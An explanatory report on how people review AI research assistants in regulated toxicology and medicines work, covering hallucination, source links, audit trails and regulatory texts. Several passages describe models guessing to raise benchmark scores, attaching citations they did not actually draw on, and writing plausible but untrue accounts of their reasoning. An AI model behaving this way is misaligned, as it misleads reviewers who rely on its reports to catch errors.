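# Human review of AI research assistants in regulated work: source links, audit trails and whether errors are caught

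## What is a human reviewer supposed to do when an AI research assistant is used in regulated work?

An AI research assistant is a computer system that uses a large language model to search, screen, extract or summarise evidence. Drug companies, toxicology consultancies and public agencies use such systems to prepare the documents behind drug approvals, chemical exposure limits and similar decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has opened its own system, Elsa, to all its staff, who use it for tasks including literature review, drafting and summarising. These systems are attractive because they could save time. According to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of a 2026 conference, FDA officials estimated that staff had been spending about half their time just gathering the information needed for a review.

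The reviewer's job, in outline, is to read what the system has produced, compare it with the documents behind it, and accept, correct or reject it before anyone relies on it. The usual name for this arrangement is "human in the loop". In its May press release on Elsa, FDA (2026) promised that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". That is a statement of policy, and it leaves open how well busy people carry the policy out. (The agency's newer pages use a different vocabulary: as FDA (2026) explained in November, US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.)

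### How a language model comes to produce a false statement

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a huge body of websites, articles and books, from which it learns patterns in language. It then writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, selecting a likely continuation of the text so far. Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, stress that this selection is based on statistical likelihood rather than factual correctness. It is also partly random, so the same request can produce a different answer on a second run. Often only the wording differs, but one different word in the middle of a sentence can change what the rest of the sentence says.

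A hallucination is output that is fluent but false or unsupported. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include any plausible language with too little grounding in the input, the retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge. The broader definition suits regulated work better, because a sentence that happens to be true but has no source is of little use to someone who has to defend it.

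Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to two causes, one of which lies in the initial training. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, subject to some correction terms. Models sort badly when facts follow no pattern. In their example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this training alone. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, while a private person's may appear only in one obituary. The dose in an old rat study probably appears rarely too.

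The other cause is how developers test their models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. Of ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* exceeds 0.9. Toxicologists would presumably welcome such a rule, because they can use "not reported" in a table of study results but not an invented dose.

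The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents and the model then writes its answer from them. Typically, the software splits the documents into passages, indexes them by meaning, finds those closest to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. Bassan and colleagues credit RAG with fewer unsupported claims and with output that a person can trace to a document. RAG reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. A model can fall back on patterns from its training even when the prompt contains the right passage, and, as Kalai and colleagues point out, models still guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

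### What makes the work regulated

In this report, a setting is regulated if an authority may inspect its documents or rely on them for a decision. Someone outside the organisation may therefore ask, perhaps years later and without having met anyone on the project, where a statement came from and who accepted it.

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane and three other organisations that publish systematic reviews. Under it, review authors remain accountable for a review's content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI. They must also declare any AI use that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies, how far bias may have distorted it, or which numbers to take from it. They generally don't need to declare help with spelling and grammar.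 Laws and agency guidance add further duties.

Suppose a company needs a daily exposure limit for a chemical, substance X, and its AI research assistant drafts a toxicology summary of 200 statements, including this one: "In a 90-day study in rats, substance X caused no harm at 10 mg per kg of body weight per day." In such a study, toxicologists give groups of rats different daily doses and compare them with rats that received none. The highest dose that causes no harm is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, and it is often the starting point for a human limit. The company's toxicologist takes 10 mg per kg as the NOAEL, divides it by 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and between one person and another, and multiplies by a body weight of 50 kg to get a limit of 5 mg a day. If the study report actually gives 1 mg per kg, a reviewer could not detect the mistake from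 the wording of the AI's statement. The correct limit would be 0.5 mg a day, so the company's limit would be ten times too high.

### What the model and the person each do

An evidence synthesis is a systematic, replicable evaluation of all the available evidence on a question. Its stages are search, screening, extraction, summary and interpretation. Bassan and colleagues argue for keeping the stages separate, with search apart from extraction and summary, so that an expert can inspect the result of one before the next begins. In *Evidence-based AI*, Luechtefeld and Hartung (2026) propose building this into the software, which could not start a stage until the record of the previous one met set criteria. The paper does not report a trial of a working system, and Luechtefeld works for a company, Insilica.

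**Search.** The person frames the question and decides in advance which populations, exposures and outcomes count. The model suggests search terms, runs queries and collects candidate documents. The person then looks for what is missing. This check matters because when Bassan and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a real chemical, its sources were often incomplete compared with those that experts had found, although guided searches also found studies that people might have overlooked. This stage should produce a log of queries, dates and databases.

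**Screening.** The model compares each title and abstract, and later the full text, with the inclusion criteria and proposes to keep or discard the study. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, a tutorial, puts the sensitivity of AI-assisted screening (the share of relevant studies it keeps) at 87.8% to 95.8% and its specificity (the share of irrelevant studies it discards) at 44.2% to 80.9%. At the lowest sensitivity, about one relevant study in eight is lost. The human reviewer confirms the final set, decides the borderline cases and records the reason for each exclusion. A single person screening abstracts also wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies, according to an estimate cited by Flemyng and colleagues. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025) therefore also encourages having the model recheck studies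 that a lone human reviewer has discarded.

**Extraction.** The model copies details such as species, dose, duration and effects from each study into a table. Under Luechtefeld and Hartung's rules, every entry links to the exact text, table cell or figure it rests on, and the model must write "not reported" rather than infer a missing value. The reviewer opens each link and checks the entry against the source. Invented numbers are the main worry at this stage. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that they can pass unnoticed into later calculations. Gartlehner and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which AI tools got between 4% and 31% of extractions wrong, with a median of 14%. Bassan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate near 1% for narrow tasks with structured output and expert review. The two figures measure different things, and newer models may well do better,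 but even a 1% rate would leave about two bad statements in the summary of substance X.

To write the summary, the model turns the table's rows into prose, grouping findings by type of effect and noting where studies disagree. The reviewer removes entries from poor studies and checks that the prose claims no more than the rows support. Luechtefeld and Hartung want the system to label every inference as an inference. For example, the software can extract "No harm at 10 mg over 90 days" from a report, but "Substance X is safe for long-term use" is an inference, even if it follows smoothly in the paragraph.

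**Interpretation.** A person chooses the study that the limit will be based on, decides whether an observed change counts as harm, and sets the safety factors. The model may lay out alternative readings or list uncertainties, but Bassan and colleagues leave the final decision to human toxicologists alone.

*A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* looked at reviews for health technology assessment (judging whether a treatment is worth paying for) and found no tool that ran fully on its own. In ScitoVation's *Large Language Models in Information Synthesis*, a vendor's paper about its own product, the AI handles intake, screening and structured extraction, while scientists remain responsible for the scope, verification and conclusions.

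There is less agreement about how much the person has to check. Gartlehner and colleagues rule out full automation of any step and make a human reviewer responsible for verifying all AI output. Bassan and colleagues describe "targeted verification" of critical items at the extraction stage, such as key toxicological endpoints and study limitations. For the summary of substance X, the first approach means 200 comparisons and the second perhaps a few dozen. Bassan and colleagues also acknowledge that checking and correcting may use up part of the time the software saves.

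### Grounding, traceability and auditability

People in this field often run these three words together, and they mean different things. The rat-study statement can illustrate all of them.

*Source grounding* means basing each statement on an identified document or passage. The rat-study statement is grounded if the assistant wrote it from, say, page 34 of the study report, but not if it came from the model's training.

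*Traceability* means being able to follow a statement back to its source through every step that changed it. For example, page 34 might give the dose as a concentration in the rats' feed, which the software converted to milligrams per kg of body weight using an assumed food intake. A reader who followed a link to page 34 would not find the "10" there, so a traceable statement also shows the conversion and the assumption.

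*Auditability* means that someone who was not there can reconstruct and judge how the result was produced. An inspector three years later would want to know which version of the model produced the sentence, which documents and instructions the model was given, and which toxicologist accepted the sentence and when. The audit trail is the time-stamped record of these details.

None of this guarantees a good conclusion. All 200 statements about substance X could be correct, each with a working link, even though the search missed a two-year study in which rats developed liver damage at 5 mg per kg. The summary would be fully traceable, but the limit would still be too weakly supported to use. A reviewer who checked every link would not find the missing study, because no link leads to it.

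An AI assistant can misjudge evidence even when no source is missing. Bassan and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT to derive a permitted daily exposure for acetyl tributyl citrate, a chemical with plenty of published toxicology. A permitted daily exposure is a dose that a person could take every day for life without expected harm. With a minimal prompt and free choice of sources, ChatGPT's answers included 5, 20, 100 and 300 mg a day. The group then restricted the model to a fixed set of documents. The starting dose still switched between 100 and 300 mg per kg from run to run, and the resulting limits were roughly 14, 25 and 100 mg a day, a sevenfold spread. The group concluded that "grounding alone is insufficient".

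This was an exploratory case study, not a benchmark, and some of the spread reflects disagreement among toxicologists. The European Food Safety Authority chose 100 mg per kg for this chemical, based on mild effects on body weight and some biochemical measures. Other assessors chose 300, and the disagreement is partly about whether certain effects are harmful or just the animal adapting. A person could therefore trace any of those three limits to real documents and find nothing misquoted. The reviewer has to judge whether the number follows from the documents, and a link to a passage does not settle that. ScitoVation, which has a commercial interest in promoting traceability, concedes that a fully traceable workflow can still produce a weak scientific conclusion.

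The case for the safeguard is much stronger for individual statements, but it assumes that the links are sound and that the reviewer uses them. A link is sound if the cited passage exists, supports the statement and is what the model actually drew on. If the report on substance X gives 1 mg but the summary gives 10 mg, the toxicologist reviewing the summary will miss the error when the link points to another study in which 10 mg is correct. The toxicologist will also miss it when the link is sound but they are 140 statements into the list and approve the sentence without opening the link.

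## What do regulators require of the record and of the reviewer?

The binding rules that apply to the toxicologist at statement 140 concern records and signatures, and most of them predate language models. Most of what medicines regulators have written about AI is either draft or advisory. The strictest of these texts, a draft on the manufacture of medicines in Europe, would bar language models from critical work, but the regulators who drafted it are reconsidering the ban.

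### Records and signatures

The main US rule on electronic records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11), which has been in force since 1997. It is binding and covers electronic records that another FDA rule requires a company to keep or submit. The company must keep a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every operator entry or action that creates, changes or deletes such a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record, and FDA may inspect and copy it. A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

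If the assistant writes 10 mg per kg in a record of this kind and the toxicologist corrects it to 1, the audit trail must keep both numbers and the time of the change. If the toxicologist leaves the 10 unchanged and signs, the record shows who approved it and when, but not whether they opened the study report.

Part 11 dates from a time when people typed entries into databases, and it doesn't mention prompts, model versions or the passages that a model received. A company could plausibly comply by recording the finished summary, the edits and the approval, but an inspector three years later could not tell from that record how the model arrived at the 10. It is also unclear how much of the work behind a literature summary has to be recorded. Part 11 does require companies to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and consistent performance, which is difficult for software that may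 answer differently on a second run.

In guidance from 2003, FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail clause. It advised companies to base the decision about where they need an audit trail on a documented risk assessment. The record-keeping requirements in its other rules stayed in force.

Inspectors also judge records by the ALCOA data-integrity principles, which say a record should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The acronym comes from guidance, but many of the duties behind it are law. For an AI-written summary, "attributable" would mean that a reader can tell which sentences came from the model, which version of the model wrote them, and who accepted them. "Contemporaneous" would mean that the company recorded this at the time rather than reconstructing it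 before an inspection. "Original" is a reason to keep the model's first output and the study report as well as the corrected text. Software can do most of this automatically, but that doesn't make the summary accurate, because a log can preserve a wrong dose.

### Evidence about medicines

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, is the main American text for data and information that support decisions about drugs. Even a final version would not be binding, because FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. The draft is about a model's credibility in one context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering a particular question. For example, a model could be credible for finding studies but not for extracting doses from them.

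The assessment has seven steps. If substance X were an impurity in a medicine, they might look like this:

1. Define the question. Which dose in the 90-day rat study caused no harm?
2. Define the context of use. The assistant copies doses and effects from study reports into a table, and a toxicologist compares each entry with the report.
3. Assess the risk. This depends on how much weight the model's output carries next to other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be.
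4. Plan how to establish credibility, with a description of the model, the data behind it, its training and the way the company will evaluate it.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

Human review matters most at steps 2 and 3. A company could argue that because its toxicologist compares every entry with the source, the model's output has little influence by itself and a lighter evaluation is enough. The strength of that argument depends on how well the toxicologist checks the entries.

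FDA's draft guidance may not cover the summary of substance X. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes uses for "operational efficiencies", such as drafting a regulatory submission, as long as they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. An assistant that only edits the prose around a table compiled by toxicologists is therefore not covered. If the assistant fills in the table, the guidance arguably applies, because a tenfold error there could change the exposure limit. Many tools do both in one run. FDA encourages companies that are unsure whether the guidance applies to ask early.

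The draft does not appear to have become final. FDA's guidance page on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still described it as a draft in mid-2026. So did *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), a trade magazine opinion article published that August.

In January 2026 FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles, which are also advisory. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* includes "human-centric by design", a clear context of use, data governance and documentation, and life cycle management. The most relevant principle here is the one on performance assessment, which covers the complete system, including how people and the AI interact, but gives no method or threshold. According to EMA (2026), drug companies' associations asked at a meeting in February for templates, checklists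 and worked examples, and for clarity on which uses of generative AI are acceptable in submissions. The regulators answered that they had no position yet on these points, and that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context.

More European guidance is planned, though little of it is for toxicologists. In June, EMA (2026) set a target of 2027 for guidance on AI in clinical development and spring 2027 for a public consultation on AI in pharmacovigilance (monitoring the side effects of medicines in use). The same month, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a data steering group recorded that early answers to a survey on AI in pharmacovigilance ranked human oversight as the most critical subject to address. Whether there will be guidance for non-clinical work, which includes animal toxicology, was still under discussion.

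### Manufacturing and the dispute over language models

Drug manufacturers have the clearest duty to review AI output, under an old rule that doesn't mention AI. 21 CFR 211.22(c) requires a manufacturer's quality unit to approve or reject the procedures and specifications that affect its products. In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to a firm that had allegedly told inspectors it used AI to create specifications, procedures and master production records. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), FDA told the firm that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, later said the agency would treat over-reliance on AI as a violation.

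This is binding law that specifies who has to review but, as National Law Review points out, not how much review is enough. If tools with greater proven reliability needed less review, companies would have a reason to build better tools. While the required amount is unclear, quality staff who may be held responsible have little reason to check less.

European regulators considered stricter rules in *Annex 22*, a six-page draft addition on AI to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that inspectors use to judge drug factories. PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, drafted the annex with EMA's inspectors, and the consultation ran from July to October 2025. In critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that are both static (they do not go on learning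 during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Under the draft, language models "should not be used" in these applications. Companies may use them in non-critical work if a person with adequate qualification and training is responsible for ensuring that the output is suitable, which is the draft's definition of a human in the loop. The draft's other principles "may be considered where applicable" in such work.

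The summary of substance X would probably count as critical. Manufacturers use daily exposure limits to decide how much residue of one medicine may remain in equipment before they make the next one in it, so a limit ten times too high could harm patients. The model affects the limit only indirectly, through a toxicologist, but a human in the loop does not by itself make a use non-critical. The draft has separate clauses for critical applications in which a model only feeds into a person's decision.

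EMA counted about 1,300 comments on the consultation. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations Ongoing Changes and What Lies Ahead* reports that many commenters objected to a categorical ban on a technology. They wanted the rules to depend on how critical the use is and on the controls and oversight around it. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group, said in an interview that the drafters had to decide whether to stop sorting models into deterministic and probabilistic and to consider their impact on patients and products instead (Cuddy and O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

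A serious argument for the ban is that test results predict a system's later performance only if the system stays close enough to the one the company tested. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, as they did for Bassan and colleagues, and the vendor may change the model without the company noticing.

Drapeau accepts that this is a real problem but thinks determinism is the wrong criterion. Drug companies already validate processes that vary, such as tests on living cells, by showing that the variation stays within known bounds. They also employ people, who vary even more, and manage this with training, procedures and named responsibility. A deterministic model could also misread 1 as 10 every time. Repeatability makes such an error easier to find in testing, but it doesn't make the answer right.

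Lifting the ban would not make the rest of the draft easy to satisfy, however. Drapeau goes through the controls that assume a different kind of model:

- The draft requires test data that developers never used in training. A company that buys access to a language model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't show this.
- It requires a record of which features of the input led to a decision. A language model can write a plausible account of its reasons, but whether the account is true is a separate matter.
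- It suggests that a model should flag a case as "undecided" when its confidence is low. A language model can assign high probability to a sentence that is false.
- It puts the model under change control. With a vendor's hosted model, the company may not know that anything has changed.

These objections are stronger than the one about random output, and they apply to a literature assistant as much as to a system on a production line. They also put more of the burden on the reviewer.

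EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with the first day open and the second reserved for the drafting group. Its questions to experts, listed on its *Good manufacturing practice* event page, show that the matter is unsettled. EMA asked how reliably guardrails (automatic controls on what a model does or produces) can prevent or detect hallucinations, what level of human oversight is still necessary once guardrails are in place and whether it is sufficient, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

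The timetable for Annex 22 has slipped. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the European Commission a final text, along with revised GMP chapters on computerised systems and documentation. By June, EMA expected publication in early 2027. On 4 November, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a compliance consultant's guest column in Pharmaceutical Online, still described the annex as a consultation draft. The ban is therefore still in the latest public text, but it is not in force.

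### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, covers both the record and the reviewer. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output. This is a modest standard, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve a statement without reading it.

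These duties do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus package. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to AI connected with products under EU safety law (Annex I).

A literature assistant for toxicologists would probably not be high-risk even then. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, policing, migration and the courts, but not preparing evidence on medicines or chemicals. Annex I includes medical devices but not medicines. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and it can exempt an Annex III system that only does preparatory work for an assessment. However, an assistant that helps a judge research facts and law is in Annex III, and a tool that forms part of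 a medical device might also be high-risk. For the summary of substance X, Articles 12 and 14 are at most a model that a company could follow voluntarily.

### Evidence reviews

Organisations that publish or use systematic reviews cannot make law, but they can reject a review. Cochrane and its partners support a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). RAISE divides the work between several groups. Developers should evaluate their tools and be open about the limits, while review authors should choose a tool that has been shown to work on the task in hand. Under the position statement by Flemyng and colleagues, which endorses RAISE, authors must justify their use of AI and show that it does not undermine the review's rigour. They should report which system and version they used, when and for what purpose.

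In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to pay for. Its 2024 position statement on AI in evidence generation covers systematic reviews in company submissions. NICE expects companies to declare their use of AI, explain why it was appropriate, and keep a human in the loop, with AI adding to human work rather than replacing it.

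Both texts are more useful than Part 11 for understanding how a summary was produced, because they cover the tool and the reasons for using it. They cover the reviewer in less detail. An author can report the model's name and version and state that two colleagues checked its output, but readers still wouldn't know how many mistakes the colleagues found or missed.

### Does any text require proof that reviewers find errors?

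None of these rules, drafts and recommendations sets a minimum catch rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects. None of them plainly requires a company to test its reviewers on AI output with known errors.

The PIC/S draft Annex 22 covers cases where a person makes the decision with input from a model and the company has tested the model less thoroughly for that reason. The description of the model's intended use should then include that person's responsibility, and the company should monitor the person's training and "consistent performance" as it would in any other manual process. The company should also keep records of the reviews, and in more critical processes a person may have to review or test every output. A column in Pharmaceutical Online interprets this to mean that a company may test the model less if it makes the reviewer a documented and monitored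 part of the process. The column adds that most teams have much more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently.

A reviewer who approves everything would satisfy a literal reading of "consistent performance". The comparison with other manual processes could support a stricter reading, because GMP already tests people whose job is to find faults. Under the European rules for sterile medicines, staff who inspect vials by eye should requalify at least once a year on samples with known defects. If regulatory inspectors treated the review of AI output the same way, companies would have to measure reviewers' catch rates, even though the annex never uses the term.

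Another clause in the draft requires the acceptance criteria for a model to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. For substance X, the company would need to know how often its toxicologists copied a dose wrongly before they had an assistant. Drapeau thinks hardly any organisation has measured such an error rate. The clause is about the model's performance, so meeting it would not show whether the toxicologist corrects the model's mistakes.

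In an opinion article, Drapeau proposes testing whether a reviewer can spot an invented reference, an unsupported causal claim or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. A pass would count only for one person using one version of one system on one task, so a change of model would mean reassessing the reviewer. No regulator has adopted this proposal. Even the clauses on monitoring reviewers, as drafted, would not clearly bind the company with the 200 statements, because PIC/S wrote them for other kinds of models and made them optional for language models.

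## How is each statement linked to its source, and what must the audit trail hold?

The binding rules cover edits and signatures but not prompts, passages or links, so the company with the 200 statements has to set most of its own requirements for source links and the audit trail. A link connects a statement to a source span, the exact stretch of text, table cell or figure that the statement is based on.

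Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that AI has made research reports easy to write, so a careful reader's main work is now to trace which passage supports which sentence, what the system ignored and where the evidence conflicts. How much of that work falls to the toxicologist depends largely on how the developers built the pipeline.

### The rat study on its way through the software

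Suppose a table on page 34 of the study report covers groups of rats that received 0, 1, 10 or 100 mg per kg of substance X a day for 90 days. The bottom row lists "no adverse effects" at 1 mg per kg and liver changes at 10 and 100. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is therefore 1 mg per kg a day, but statement 140 of the AI's summary gives it as 10. The mistake could have entered at several points, and some of the automatic checks would miss it.

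The software first turns the PDF into text. A PDF stores the position of each character on the page but usually not which characters form a sentence or a table row, so a program called a parser has to infer this. Parsers are often weakest on tables. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Supplementing a Food Extrusion Dataset* reports that GROBID, a common parser, skips figures and extracts tables poorly, so the team wrote its own table extractor. If the parser shifts the bottom row by one column, "no adverse effects" ends up under 10, and every later step uses the wrong text. A link should therefore open the original page and not just the extracted text.

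At intake the software should also compute a hash of the file, a short code that a standard formula derives from the contents. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, so an inspector can later confirm that the archived PDF is the one the company used.

Next the software cuts the text into passages and gives each an identifier. TrialMind, the system in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, does this and has the model return every extracted value with an index that leads back to the source. A link to a whole study report leaves the toxicologist with hundreds of pages to search, while a very short passage can separate a number from the column heading needed to interpret it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, cut Wikipedia pages into passages of 100 tokens and began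 each with the page's title, which preserves at least some context.

Retrieval then determines which passages reach the model. Wallat's group used a keyword search to find 30 candidates, re-ranked them with a second program, and gave the model the top five. If page 34 had ranked sixth, the model would have written without it. The log should therefore list the passages the model received, in order, or nobody will be able to tell later whether page 34 was among them.

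*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for linking claims to sources at the writing step, tested with 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about four clinical guidelines. The prompt instructs the model to write short prose and follow each claim with a marker that contains the identifier of a guideline section and a short quote copied word for word from that section. An interface can show the marker as a number that opens the quote. For substance X, the quote might be "no adverse effects".

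The software now has to split the answer into claims. The rat-study sentence contains several: the animals were rats, the study lasted 90 days, and 10 mg per kg caused no harm. A link to the report's title page would support the first two but not the dose. Zhang and colleagues split answers into sentences, have a model pick out those that contain a checkable claim, and treat each citation as support only for the claim sentence just before it. Other systems attach citations to fragments. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a citation on the single word "tallest", where the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A program has to restore the missing subject before it can check the link. In a toxicology summary, it would be worth treating every number as a separate claim.

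The design by Zhang and colleagues uses two checks to match a claim to its span. First, ordinary code tests whether the quote occurs in the cited section, with some tolerance for formatting differences and words left out in the middle. Then another language model receives only the question, the claim and the quotes, and judges whether the quotes support the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradict it.

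The first of these checks catches invented quotes well, but it would pass "no adverse effects", a genuine quote from page 34 that doesn't mention a dose. In this test, Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%, mostly because the model had quoted too little. When the software searched the same guideline sections again for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. A pipeline can therefore repair many weak links before a person sees them, but it can't repair the shifted table this way, because both checks use the parsed text, where 10 appears above "no adverse effects".

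Claims that fail a check or on which the sources disagree need a visible flag. If the report's abstract gives 10 and the table gives 1, the toxicologist should see both numbers, because choosing between them is a scientific decision that software should not make silently. Rasheed and Banerjee propose four measures of an auditable system, one of which is whether it shows contradictions openly. The other three are roughly how many claims have a link, whether the linked sources support the claims, and how much effort an audit takes.

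The toxicologist then accepts, corrects or rejects the statement. *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow* (Frutuoso, 2025) recommends that two people check critical claims and numerical results and record their sign-off, and that someone reread the primary source for high-impact claims. A NOAEL would qualify for both checks. The workflow is a proposal, and the paper does not test how many errors the second person finds.

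### Three ways of producing a citation

Quite different processes can produce the citation number at the end of a sentence. Wallat and colleagues distinguish these processes by when the documents enter them.

In some systems, the model answers from what it learned in training, and the software then searches for a document that agrees. If the passage it finds really supports the statement, an auditor can conclude that a source for it exists. The auditor also knows that the statement did not come from that passage, because the model had no documents when it wrote.

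Other systems retrieve documents, let the model write an answer without citations, and then run a separate search for sources to attach. The log can show that page 34 was in the prompt, but the citation comes from the later search, which may return a document the model never received. To find out what the model was given, an auditor should check the list of passages retrieved for the prompt rather than the citations.

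Finally, the model can write the answer and the citations together, as in the prompt by Zhang and colleagues. An auditor who finds the cited passage in the logged prompt can conclude that the model could have used it, but not that it did, since a model can write a dose from memory and cite the nearest passage that contains the same number. Wallat and colleagues call the citations from both methods that search for sources after the answer is written unfaithful "by design", because those citations cannot reflect how the model produced the answer. Citations written with the answer may reflect that process, but they are not guaranteed to.

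*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding citations after the text is written as the default for high-stakes work. It compares this approach with citing while writing on four datasets. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited. Citing afterwards scored 75% and covered 74%. On a dataset of scientific papers there was hardly any difference. Most methods were tested on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model that was already old at the time, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The trade-off the paper describes between citing a lot and citing precisely may still apply to newer models.

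The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Saxena's group measured whether citations point to the right sources, while Wallat's group asks whether a citation shows where the statement came from. A link from a later search can serve a toxicologist who only wants to know whether the figure 10 is correct. The later search may even help, since it gives the software a second chance to find the table. But the link doesn't show an inspector how 10 got into the summary. The repair step in *Verifiable by Construction* has the same drawback, because it improves the evidence for a claim by replacing the quote the model chose with one the software found later. A company can get both benefits by keeping the original citation, adding the new one, and labeling each with the step that produced it.

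Some methods that look for sources after an answer is written do try to trace how the model produced it. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that link an answer to documents using signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns, which show how strongly the model weighted each part of its input. These methods need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from a vendor usually doesn't have.

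### Extraction into fixed fields

At the extraction stage, the assistant can fill in a table instead of writing prose. In this method, called schema-constrained extraction, developers define the table's fields in advance and specify what each may contain. For example, the species field might accept only names from a fixed list, and the dose field only a number with a unit.

One way to enforce such rules is constrained decoding, which limits the tokens the model can choose from. *GOFlowLLM* allows only the tokens for "yes" and "no" when the model answers a question in its flowchart. Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of the answer. It can do harm if the developers forget to allow "not reported", because the model then has to choose a value that the source doesn't contain.

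A schema can also separate the source's words from the model's. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), each field has slots for keywords, a summary, an interpretation and a verbatim quote from the source paper, so a reviewer can tell quotation from interpretation.

In *From chaos to clarity* (BMC Medical Research Methodology, 2026), Mortezaagha and colleagues applied the approach to 734 full-text PDFs about measuring blood levels of direct oral anticoagulants, a family of blood thinners. They used Mistral OCR 3, a commercial model that works from page images. The software sent the model up to eight pages at a time, with five schemas covering study design, patients, laboratory methods, outcomes and diagnostic performance. They instructed the model not to guess, to leave a field empty if the article lacked the information or was ambiguous, and to copy the exact sentences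 behind each major classification.

The model worked on each group of pages separately, so the software had to merge the results. For fields that can have only one value, such as the year of publication, the software sent the record to a person if the results differed between groups. For fields that can have several values, such as the drugs measured, it combined the values, removed duplicates and kept every distinct supporting quote. The average article took 11 seconds.

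To measure correctness, two reviewers examined a random sample of 50 studies. They counted a field as correct only if the value matched the article and the quoted evidence supported it without any inference, which is a demanding standard. The group did this before and after improving its definitions and prompts with the help of a specialist:

| Type of information | Correct before | Correct after |
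|---|---|---|
| Definitions of clinical outcomes, length of follow-up | 33% | 95% |
| Timing of the blood sample relative to the dose | 70% | 90% |
| Study design | 75% | 100% |
| Numeric thresholds for drug concentration | 100% | 100% |

Across all 13 types of information, the later scores ranged from 90% to 100%. With a sample of 50, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 93%. When a field required evidence and the information was available, the model supplied a supporting sentence more than 99% of the time.

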